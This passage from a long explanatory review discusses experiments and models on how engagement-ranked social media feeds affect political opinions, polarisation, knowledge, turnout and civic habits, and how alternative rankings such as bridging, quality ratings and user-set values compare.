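| Prioritises issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist's account | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | −0.7 |

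None of the figures in the last column differs significantly from zero. The intervals in the middle column are wide because only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger than the estimates. Testing many questions separately can produce chance findings, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations to the right (0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

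Switching the ranking off had no effect, and a small sample can't explain why, because that experiment included 3,759 people, about three times as many as the one that switched the ranking on. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the index would have moved by about −0.12, but it moved by +0.02.

A separate measure combining affective polarisation and party identification barely changed in either direction. People can evidently change their minds about Zelensky or the Trump investigations without changing party or disliking the other side more. The opinion changes seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

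The direction of the change fits what people saw in the ranked feed. Ranking raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and of liberal posts by 1.0, compared with the chronological feed. It also lowered news organisations' share of posts from 26.7% to 11.3%.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi described users' shift towards conservative positions as a by-product of promoting whatever attracts engagement, which in this case happened to be more conservative content. He thought the same kind of ranking could favour other views elsewhere.

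Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, offer a related explanation for an apparent tilt to the right. They simulated a Twitter-like platform with 6,363 French accounts and found that engagement ranking favoured politicians whose views matched each user's. Averaging over all users could make this look like a preference for the right. But matching can't fully explain the tilt on X, because the ranking there also raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw, from 5.4% to 9.3%.

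X has since replaced the ranking system that Gauthier and colleagues tested, so their results may not apply to today's feed.

### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues argue that this happens because the ranking changes whom people follow. Suppose a woman moves from the chronological feed to For You, sees a clip from a conservative activist and follows him. If she later moves back, she will still see his posts, because the chronological feed shows posts from everyone she follows. Someone who has used For You for years may have found dozens of accounts this way, and would still be following them after switching off the ranking.

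The data on followed accounts support this. People who switched the ranking on followed a larger number of conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, but not a larger number of liberal accounts. The researchers also compared the posts that would have appeared in the two groups' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Among people who had switched, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5). This comparison used only people who agreed to record their feeds with a browser extension, and just 599 participants did so in the final survey.

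The explanation could reconcile the results from X with those from Meta. Guess and colleagues tested the effect of removing a ranking people were used to, as did half of the X experiment, and neither found a measurable change in political attitudes. Only the X experiment also tested the effect of adding a ranking, and it found that opinions changed.

The opinions of X users also fit the idea. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 33.4% did not view Zelensky positively, compared with 40.9% of those who switched to For You for seven weeks and 41.0% of those who had used For You all along. On the Trump investigations, the figures, in the same order, were 19.6%, 25.2% and 23.4%. Seven weeks of For You seem to have been enough to bring those who switched level with established users.

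However, the established users were not originally assigned to For You at random. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for everything. For example, people who choose a chronological feed may like being in control and may react differently to a ranked one. A better test would randomly assign new users their first feed, before they have followed anyone.

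Experiments in which people leave a platform provide another check, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. They also cite a 2020 study in which deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, although that effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

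The 2018 result is weaker support than it looks because the study's polarisation index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook unsurprisingly changed the answers to that question, and the study's two measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the position of posts on X that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or animosity towards the other party, and left the rest of the ranking alone. Participants installed a browser extension that worked only on the For You feed. Each time they loaded the feed, X sent a batch of 35 posts, including five advertisements. The extension intercepted the batch and sent the text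 to the researchers' server, which scored the posts and moved the hostile ones up or down, depending on the participant's group, before the participant saw them.

Moving hostile posts down made people feel warmer towards the other party, and moving them up made people feel colder. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that experiments like this usually require the platform's help, which companies rarely give. The browser extension made that help unnecessary, and it raises the possibility of re-ranking feeds to reduce hostility.

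This result is compatible with the other two experiments, which found no effect on affective polarisation. A chronological feed also contains hostile posts, so comparing it with a ranked feed tests only the effect of the extra hostility that ranking adds. In the 2023 Twitter audit described earlier, that extra hostility amounted to only eight in every hundred political tweets. Piccardi and colleagues could make a larger change because they moved hostile posts directly. Hostile posts can therefore affect people's feelings even if switching to a chronological feed removes too few of them to matter.

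### How a minority of keen users can tilt a ranking

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio) uses an economic model to explain why a ranking might promote extreme content even if most users are moderate. People in the model look for information about a question, such as whether a vaccine is worth having. The model places each person's initial view and each news item on a line, with most of both near the middle.

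People click on items and may then "highlight" them, meaning like or share them. The platform ranks items by popularity:

**popularity = clicks + (weight × highlights)**

The main result comes from two assumptions about highlighting. The model assumes that people highlight only items within half a standard deviation of their own view, and that people with more extreme views are more likely to be highlighters at all. In the simplest version of the model's formula, the chance of being a highlighter is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% for someone one standard deviation away and 86% for someone two standard deviations away.

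The table shows the results for three items with 100 clicks each. For simplicity, it assumes that people are equally likely to click on items from either side.

| Position of the item | Highlights | Popularity if highlights have no weight | Popularity if their weight is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 1.5 | 100 | 115 |
| One standard deviation away | 8.4 | 100 | 184 |
| Two standard deviations away | 4.9 | 100 | 149 |

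When highlights have no weight, the three items tie. When they have a weight of 10, the item one standard deviation from the middle comes first and the moderate item comes last. The most extreme item is only second because few people hold views close to it. People are more likely to click on items near the top, so the leading item gets more clicks and therefore more highlights, which keep it first. Moderates then read more extreme news because keener users with similar views highlighted it.

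Germano and colleagues prove that raising the weight increases engagement, polarisation and misinformation together. They measure polarisation as the distance between what the two sides read, and misinformation as the distance between what people read and the truth. In the main version of the model, the truth is close to the middle, so extreme items are also inaccurate. Someone who thinks one side is right about vaccines could accept the result on polarisation but not the one on misinformation.

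The assumption that people with extreme views highlight more is realistic for political news. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people with strong views shared a disproportionate amount of the political news, but not of sport or entertainment. The model's popularity ranking is cruder than the feeds described earlier, which predict what each person will do. When Germano and colleagues personalised the ranking by giving more influence to people on the user's own side, polarisation rose further but misinformation did not.

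The model also assumes that people click on items largely because of where they appear. Studies of YouTube reviewed by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give some reason for caution about this assumption. Researchers using automated accounts showed that YouTube recommends like-minded videos to partisan viewers, but some of those accounts followed the recommendations blindly, which real people don't do. Studies of real browsing records found that recommendations were not the main reason people watched ideologically extreme videos.

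Germano and colleagues looked for the predicted effect after Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared people who got political information online, especially from Facebook, with people who did not, before and after the change. The online group became more likely to report extreme positions, and their affective polarisation rose relative to the other group's.

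This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people chose whether to use Facebook. Italy held a general election in March 2018, for example, and the campaign may have stirred up people who follow politics online more than those who don't. But because Facebook changed the ranking for everybody, the comparison could pick up effects that an experiment on a few thousand users would miss.

### Years, young people and whole societies

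An effect too small to detect in a few weeks could still matter if it accumulated. Suppose that every six weeks of ranked feeds raised affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, about the smallest effect that the Meta experiment could detect. If none of the increase faded, ten years would add 2.6 standard deviations, more than twice the rise of about 1.1 in the United States between 1978 and 2020. If each increase faded within weeks, the total would never grow much beyond 0.03. The experiment is compatible with both possibilities.

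There is some reason to doubt that feeds caused most of the rise in American affective polarisation. It was growing for decades before engagement-ranked feeds existed, and many other countries with the same platforms have seen no similar trend. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Feeds could still have contributed since then, as far more people have used ranked feeds in that period.

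The experiments also provide little evidence about young people. Guess and colleagues recruited only adults, and the average participant in the X experiment was about 50. Most people that age have been choosing between the same two parties for decades. A sixteen-year-old who first hears of a politician through a feed has fewer settled opinions and may be easier to influence. But teenagers who use X or Facebook mainly for sport might see too little politics for it to affect them.

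Finally, random assignment can't reveal an effect that reaches both groups equally. In the Meta experiment, participants with a chronological feed still saw posts shared by friends, who may have found them through their own ranked feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking can also change what people write. The loss of civility among politicians, mentioned earlier, would reach both groups this way.

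To detect such an effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities at a time. For instance, it could introduce a new ranking in a randomly chosen half of a country's cities a year before the rest. This experiment would miss part of the effect, because residents would still see posts by national politicians and have friends in other cities. But it could show whether local councillors began to write differently and whether their constituents came to like each other less.

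## Do feeds leave people better or worse equipped for public life?

People who leave Facebook for a few weeks know slightly less about the news and take less part in politics online. This is evidence against the simplest criticism of feeds, that they keep people ignorant and passive. But researchers have measured knowledge and participation much more thoroughly than civic habits, such as checking a claim or hearing an opponent out. The argument that feeds train users instead of forming citizens depends mainly on how feeds affect those habits.

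### What people know after leaving Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections in the United States. These users reported higher well-being than those who kept using Facebook, but knew less about the news.

In 2020, some of the same researchers ran a much larger experiment with Meta's cooperation, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of these users $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Because both groups left for the first week,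 the experiment measured the effect of staying away for the other five.

The researchers asked about the candidates' policies, recent events mixed with invented ones, and true and false claims circulating at the time. Leaving Facebook lowered knowledge of recent events by about 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. That is a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a degree. Those who left were less likely to know, for example, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court.

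They may also have become slightly better at telling true claims from false ones. Fewer believed that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots. But the overall improvement was 0.04 standard deviations and did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set to account for testing many outcomes.

The table shows the broader results in standard deviations. The last row combines questions on happiness, depression and anxiety, and comes from a companion paper, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues.

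| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge overall | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Political participation | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Affective polarisation | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Emotional state | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Leaving had no detectable effect on how far apart the two parties' supporters were on the issues either. In 2018, it had narrowed that gap by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may hear about a presidential campaign from so many sources that losing one makes little difference, or that the two studies asked about different issues.

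The American pattern for knowledge and well-being also appeared in France. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) found both effects in an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election.

### Why the loss of knowledge matters

Feeds do not seem mainly to keep people from informing themselves, because people who left Facebook in the 2020 experiment used very little of the spare time to catch up on the news. The comparison group spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. Those who left spent about 8 more minutes a day than that group on other social apps, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more on news apps. They also reported getting political information about one time fewer a week, out of 26, and the sources they used less included television and news websites. Facebook had apparently been showing them news they did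 not go looking for, and losing it did not necessarily lead them to seek news elsewhere.

The 2018 experiment is also relevant to the premise that feeds take time people would otherwise spend on civic practice. Among the offline activities that increased, Allcott and colleagues single out watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. Socialising may well include arguing about politics, but neither activity is much like serving on the committees and juries that Mill had in mind.

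A critic can still object that the experiments were too short and too small in scope. Someone who cancelled a newspaper subscription years ago because the headlines were free on Facebook is unlikely to renew it for a five-week experiment. If everybody left Facebook, newspapers might also change what they cover and how they reach readers, and Allcott and colleagues warn that their experiment cannot capture such effects. The participants were also unusual, in that only 52,821 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate.

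The results also do not show that engagement ranking informs people, because leaving Facebook removes friends, groups and news pages as well as the ranking. The experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one during the same election is a better test of the ranking, and according to Iyer it found no difference in political knowledge or turnout. The gain in knowledge therefore seems to come from having a feed with news in it, however the posts are ordered.

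### Posting, petitions and votes

The fall in participation is the largest effect in the table. Allcott and colleagues counted six activities, including attending a protest, giving money to a campaign and talking about politics with someone. The decline came mainly from people signing fewer online petitions and posting less about politics, which is to be expected when they have no account. A supporter of participatory democracy might consider this a civic loss, but someone who values deliberation would first want to know what the posts said.

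Leaving either platform had no detectable effect on turnout, measured by both state voting records and people's own reports. The experiment could rule out changes of more than about 1.6 percentage points. Smaller effects could still matter in a close election, and Facebook has produced effects that small by showing people a voting reminder.

The first test of a Facebook message encouraging people to vote covered 61 million users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) found that the message increased actual voting. According to Live Science's *Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout*, a version without information about friends had no effect, while turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher among users whose version included it. The researchers estimated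 that the message directly led about 60,000 people to vote, and another 280,000 because their close friends had received it.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. A banner above the feed reminded people that it was election day, linked to a page for finding a polling station, and showed as many as four friends who had already reported voting. People could press a button to tell their friends they had voted. Separately, some users saw stories in their feed about friends who had pressed the button.

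The banner and the stories together raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for whether people had voted in 2010. They had matched 14.5 million of the users who received both to voting records, from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters. The national estimate is therefore:

**0.0024 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 90,000 extra votes**

Each close friend who received the banner raised a person's own chance of voting by another 0.10 percentage points. People had five close friends on average, so this added about 180,000 votes. The total of 270,000 is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.03 to 0.44 percentage points, or about 11,000 to 160,000 votes.

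The banner appeared at the top of the screen whether or not the company expected the user to click on it. The stories about voting competed with everything else in the feed, and they had no detectable effect on the close friends of the people who saw them. This suggests that a fixed place outside the ranking spreads a civic message better, but Jones and colleagues point out that the stories also lacked the banner's button and polling-station link.

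A platform could use the same power unfairly. Facebook assigned the banner to 98% of eligible adults and left out a small random group for comparison. If it had shown the banner only in areas that favoured one party, it would have been mobilising that party's voters. A reminder also prompts only a single act, and someone who votes because four friends' names are on the screen may not vote at the next election if the names aren't there.

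### Adding news to people's feeds, and taking it away

*Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) tested what happens when people follow news accounts on apps they don't usually use for news. In March 2024, the researchers asked people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and switch on notifications. A randomly chosen group followed news accounts, such as France Info or the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, and the others followed accounts about subjects such as cooking, art or films. The analysis covered 3,395 people.

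The news group improved more on a current affairs quiz, by 0.12 of a question, or about one extra correct answer for every eight people. They also became better at telling true stories from false ones, because they believed more true stories rather than rejecting more false ones. Their trust in the news rose by 0.13 standard deviations.

These effects are small, as one would expect from adding two accounts to the hundreds a person may already follow. They appeared even though nobody made the participants read anything. Some participants' comments suggested they had not known they could follow news organisations on these apps. Afterwards, 51% of the news group said they were unlikely to unfollow the accounts.

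Much of the gain may have come from notifications. Altay and colleagues found no significant gains among people who followed the accounts but did not show that they had switched on notifications. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose whether to switch them on, and those who did may have been more attentive in general. The result fits those of the voting banner, since a notification also reaches people without depending on a feed's ranking.

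Facebook has moved in the other direction by ranking news lower. Jenkins (2026), in *Reprogramming the Public Sphere*, quotes research by Talaga and colleagues, who found that reactions to news on Facebook fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to other pages increased. A general decline in Facebook use would not explain that contrast. But reactions don't measure how much news people read or what they learned from it, so the effect on public knowledge is still unknown.

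Meta has defended its treatment of news by calling news "highly substitutable", according to Altay and colleagues, presumably meaning that other content can easily replace it in a feed. But the deactivation experiments suggest that readers could not replace news on Facebook so easily, since people who lost it spent only a minute more a day on news apps and ended up knowing less.

The demotion also means the 2018 and 2020 results may be out of date. If people learned from Facebook because news turned up in their feeds, someone who leaves a feed with little news loses less knowledge. Critics who say feeds fail to inform people may therefore have a stronger case now than in 2020.

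### The broader research on digital media

Experiments like these make up a small part of the research on digital media and democracy. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles. Most of the evidence linked digital media use to more political participation and, less consistently, to more political knowledge and more varied news. It also linked use to lower trust in institutions, greater polarisation and more support for populists.

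Most of the benefits appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and most of the harms in Europe and the United States. The meaning of a result can also depend on the country. Lower trust in government may be a bad sign in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it may mean that people have found out what the government is doing.

The review provides little evidence about engagement ranking in particular, because its definition of digital media includes everything from internet access to individual social networks. Only 24 of the articles offered evidence of cause and effect. In the rest, being politically active might have led people to use digital media more, rather than the reverse.

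The benefits may also be less certain than they look. On outcomes such as participation, knowledge and trust, studies that did not share their data reported 103 beneficial associations and 33 harmful ones, while studies that shared their data reported 19 beneficial and 14 harmful. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest this may be because many studies of participation are surveys, and survey researchers often don't publish their data.

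The review's search for articles ended in September 2021, before the experiments on Meta's and X's feeds were published. The later deactivation experiments support its findings on online participation and partly support those on knowledge, but the 2020 experiment did not find that deactivation reduced polarisation. Altay and colleagues also cite a more recent meta-analysis of political learning, which found no link between social media use and learning in observational studies, but small gains in learning in experiments.

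### What young Europeans find in their feeds

The experiments provide little evidence about young people, but *Algorithms and Democracy* (Räsänen, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, looks at what they see on social media. It describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok and X that the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, carried out in Finland, France and Romania with 24 invented users aged 18 to 24.

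Each invented user browsed seven times. At first the accounts showed no particular interest in politics. They then followed parties from across the spectrum and lingered on political posts, and finally showed interest only in the left or only in the right. The researchers repeated the audit in Finland and classified all 1,719 political posts that the accounts saw in the two rounds.

Only about 3% of these posts were outright false, but facts were also scarce. About 67% were opinion or entertainment, such as memes about politicians, and another 7% made claims that the researchers could not verify. Only 26% contained claims that they could check, and most of those were true. A student who relied on such a feed would see plenty of opinions about immigration but might not learn what the government was proposing to do about it.

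Of the posts that the researchers could classify politically, 58% were right-wing, 26% left-wing and 16% centrist. Even accounts that had shown interest only in the left received 182 right-wing posts and 59 left-wing ones. However, the results varied widely. Right-wing posts dominated the Finnish accounts' Instagram feeds in the first round but were absent from them in the second.

This unpredictability could affect how people develop as citizens even if the political balance evened out. Choosing sources is a skill, and people learn skills by seeing the results of what they do. Someone who follows three parties to get a fuller picture, and then sees the feed fill with unrelated memes, gets no useful feedback on that choice.

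The audit used only 24 new accounts, which gave the ranking little history to work with and can't represent millions of young people. Räsänen and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the tilt to the right comes from the ranking, from what creators post or from what users prefer. In an accompanying survey of 3,063 people aged 18 to 29, 29% thought their feeds leaned left and 25% thought they leaned right. But in Finland, 44% of those strongly on the left said the content they saw matched their views very poorly, compared with 5% of those strongly on the right.

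The survey also covered how political discussions on social media made people feel. About half reported a negative emotion, most often disappointment, while about one in five reported a positive one. Because the survey recorded emotions at only one point in time, it can't show whether people who are regularly disappointed by political discussion come to avoid it.

### The missing measures of civic habit

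None of the experiments above measured whether people became more or less likely to listen to an opponent, check a claim before repeating it, or work out a decision with others. The ten outcomes that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found most often in the literature don't include these habits either. Exposure to varied opinions is on their list, but a person can see an opposing view without considering it.

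Newer projects have similar gaps. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a plan for people in 23 countries to use social media less for two weeks. Its four main outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes to other groups, and well-being. Wertz, Babinska and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tests that used Instagram advertisements to show public affairs information to people who don't follow the news. They aimed to change beliefs, attitudes and intentions, but intentions are only a rough guide to habits.

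Some studies come closer by measuring dispositions. In the experiment by Altay and colleagues, following the news did not change people's interest in politics or their confidence that they could understand it. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, deactivating their accounts did not detectably change whether people saw American elections as fair and free of fraud. Believing that elections are fair should make it easier to accept defeat, but the experiment did not test whether people would do so.

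*I Feel Informed?*, a survey of South Korean internet users in 2022 and 2023, found that people who came across more news by chance on social media felt better informed but did no better on a quiz. They were also more likely to believe that important news would find them, which could discourage them from looking for it. These results are correlations, so they don't show that the feeds caused the belief. In the French and German experiment, by contrast, people learned more without feeling better informed.

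Some evidence on whether people check what they read goes against the critics. Räsänen and colleagues cite studies by Swart, who found that young people may question where a story came from when a feed shows them one they had not looked for. They also cite Karlsen and Aalberg, who found that people were more sceptical of a news item shared on Facebook than of the same item on a news site. A feed might therefore give people practice in doubting what they read. But doubting a story is easier than finding out whether it is true, and people who doubt everything will also reject accurate reports.

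The argument's weakest premise is about habits, which tests of knowledge don't measure, and this is the central gap in the evidence. Suppose two women get the same score on a current affairs quiz. One saw a headline about a hospital closure, read the article, and rang her brother, who works there, to check it. The other saw the headline in a notification and swiped it away. They would look equally well equipped for public life from their quiz scores, and from turnout records too if both voted.

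The experiments may also have been too short for people to lose a habit of many years or gain a new one, though long enough for them to miss some news. The news-following experiment lasted two weeks, and the American deactivation experiments lasted four and six. People's habits of using the platforms did change, however. In the weeks after the 2020 payments ended, people who had left Facebook spent 23% less time on it than the comparison group, and those who had left Instagram spent 15% less time on it.

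Researchers could measure at least some civic habits with methods they already use. In the 2020 experiment, 5,691 of the Facebook participants let the researchers record which news and social media apps and websites they used. With more detailed records, researchers could see whether people who come across a disputed claim open the article or look for a second source, and whether they do so less often after a year with an engagement-ranked feed. Listening and deliberating would be harder to record because much of both happens in person, so researchers would have to watch people talk to each other.

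## What happens when a feed is ranked by something other than engagement?

Ranking by something other than engagement can make a feed somewhat less hostile or misleading, and it sometimes increases use in the long run. Companies and researchers have tried survey answers, quality ratings, users' own values, and approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Most of these methods are meant to reduce harm, and none of the tests below measured whether people gained civic habits such as checking a claim.

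### Going back to chronological order

The simplest alternative is to show the newest posts first, a rule that anyone can understand. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook, this reduced the uncivil content users saw but increased the content from untrustworthy sources. Showing the newest posts first also favours people who post often. Users who switch to it still follow the accounts they found through the ranked feed.

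Companies dislike chronological feeds because people use them less. Twitter kept some users on one from 2016 for comparison, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). That paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, is based on a workshop of platform staff and academics, where other platforms reported that time spent and retention stayed substantially lower on chronological feeds for months or years.

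The rate of "marginally abusive" posts was also about 8% higher for the Twitter users with chronological feeds than for other users. Twitter's ranked feed included measures of quality as well as engagement predictions, and the quality measures may explain the difference, so it doesn't mean that engagement predictions keep abuse out.

### Asking users and rating quality

A platform can ask users whether a post was worth their time, but it can do this for only a tiny fraction of the posts they see. It trains a model on the answers to predict what each user would say about every other post. The prediction becomes another weighted term in the value model. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys.

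Predictions of users' survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which explains only about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters. People tend to give nearly everything four or five out of five, which may be why one YouTube survey used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts using predictions of whether users would say they were "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The effect of surveys on retention is less clear. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but that others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

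The evidence is better for quality ratings, which give a post the same score for every viewer. Paid raters, or software trained to imitate them, can assign the scores. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above a comparison group's.

Facebook ran the opposite test by removing some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more post views, but after two years they were less active. A typical launch test of one or two weeks would have missed this reversal.

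### Choosing better weights

A company can also keep its predictions of likes, comments and shares but change how much each one counts. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out which weights would serve users best. Their answer depends on how well an action tracks what users value and on how noisy the platform's predictions of that action are:

**best weight for users ∝ how well the action tracks value ÷ variance of the prediction**

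Suppose pressing "love" tracks value twice as well as pressing "like", with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. But people press "love" less often, so the platform has less data, and its predictions of loves have a variance of 4, compared with 1 for likes. The best weights for love and like are then in the ratio 0.2 to 0.4. A like should count twice as much as a love, even though it is a weaker sign of value, because the platform can predict it more reliably.

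The model also covers creators who fish for reactions. When two creators compete for the top place, both put the same effort into attracting reactions, so users get the same ranking as if neither had tried, and the creators have wasted their time. Creators therefore benefit when the ranking gives weight to actions that are hard to manipulate, while users are unaffected. This assumes that fishing for reactions doesn't change the value of the posts. The Polish party that turned negative after Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a reason to doubt that.

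Milli and colleagues tried their weights on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They treated the "love" reaction as the sign that someone valued a link, then re-ranked popular links from 2017. Compared with Facebook's weights at the time, the new weights put less misinformation and better-quality websites at the top. They also produced more value for users, but this result is less impressive because the researchers used the love reaction both to set the weights and to measure value. No user saw the new rankings, so the test can't show what would happen to time on platform or retention.

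### Letting users decide

*Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends giving people a choice of recommender systems, including at least one designed for their long-term benefit. It also recommends that platforms make such a system the default for minors, disclose the data and weights behind their rankings, and run long experiments and publish the results. The YouTube and Facebook tests support the call for long experiments, because their early results were the opposite of the long-term effects.

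The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* gives users much finer control. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and wealth. Users set a slider for each value between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each score by its slider setting and adds up the results. If someone sets caring to 1 and wealth to −1, a post about neighbours cooking for a sick man might score 5, and one showing off a sports car might score −4.

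The researchers tested whether people could tell the difference. In the first experiment, 141 American X users compared their usual feed with one ranked by a value they held strongly, without knowing which was which. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, against 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with about 62% for those who moved more than one. Finer control may therefore make its effects harder to recognise. Each experiment lasted a single session, so it is unclear whether people would use such a feed for longer or keep coming back to it. The system could only reorder posts that X's ranking had already selected.

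Most people may never touch the sliders. User controls other than following accounts typically attract a few per cent of users at most. An internal Meta document from 2021 shows how much the default matters. When people had to choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. One platform at the workshop increased the use of controls as much as tenfold with techniques such as placing a control on every post.

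Even rarely used controls can improve a ranking. In 2022, Facebook used a model to predict what people would dislike, based on data from features such as the small "X" in the corner of each post. When the ranking included this prediction, a survey measure of whether posts helped people understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and one of whether they led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. The model makes predictions for everyone, so users who never press the button can benefit too. However, groups can try to suppress posts they disagree with by reporting them, so some platforms limit how much such signals count.

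### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose a platform has two equal-sized groups of users who usually disagree, and it has to rank two posts.

| Post | Liked by group A | Liked by group B | Average | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about group B's leader | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Plan for flood defences | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

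The flood plan scores slightly higher than the joke on the average rate, 55% to 50%. It scores much higher on the lower of the two groups' rates, 55% to 10%, because a post needs support from both groups to do well on that measure. A personalised engagement ranking would put the joke first for members of group A, because they are much more likely to like it than the flood plan.

X's Community Notes lets users add corrections to misleading posts, and favours notes that people with different views rate as helpful. Facebook found in an internal study in 2020 that comments which attracted a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

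But this ranking can push down true posts. If the first post were an accurate report that group B's leader had taken bribes, it might still get the same 90% and 10% approval. Other versions of bridging use software to look for traits in the text, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, instead of counting approval. These versions can favour a well-argued post that one side dislikes, but only if the software recognises a good argument.

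### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of alternatives to engagement ranking took place around the 2024 US presidential election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five rankings with the platforms' own. Three were chosen through a competition among researchers, and the team added the other two. A browser extension changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months.

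| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with traits such as compassion and curiosity | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
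| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

Diverse Approval used the lower-of-two rule from the example above. A language model predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each post. The lower rating became the post's score, and a post needed at least 3 from each side to qualify. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats, so the weak result may be due to poor predictions rather than a flaw in bridging itself.

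Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points, equal to about two and a half years of its long-term growth in the United States. Because the study had ten main outcomes, a result like this could arise by chance, but the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

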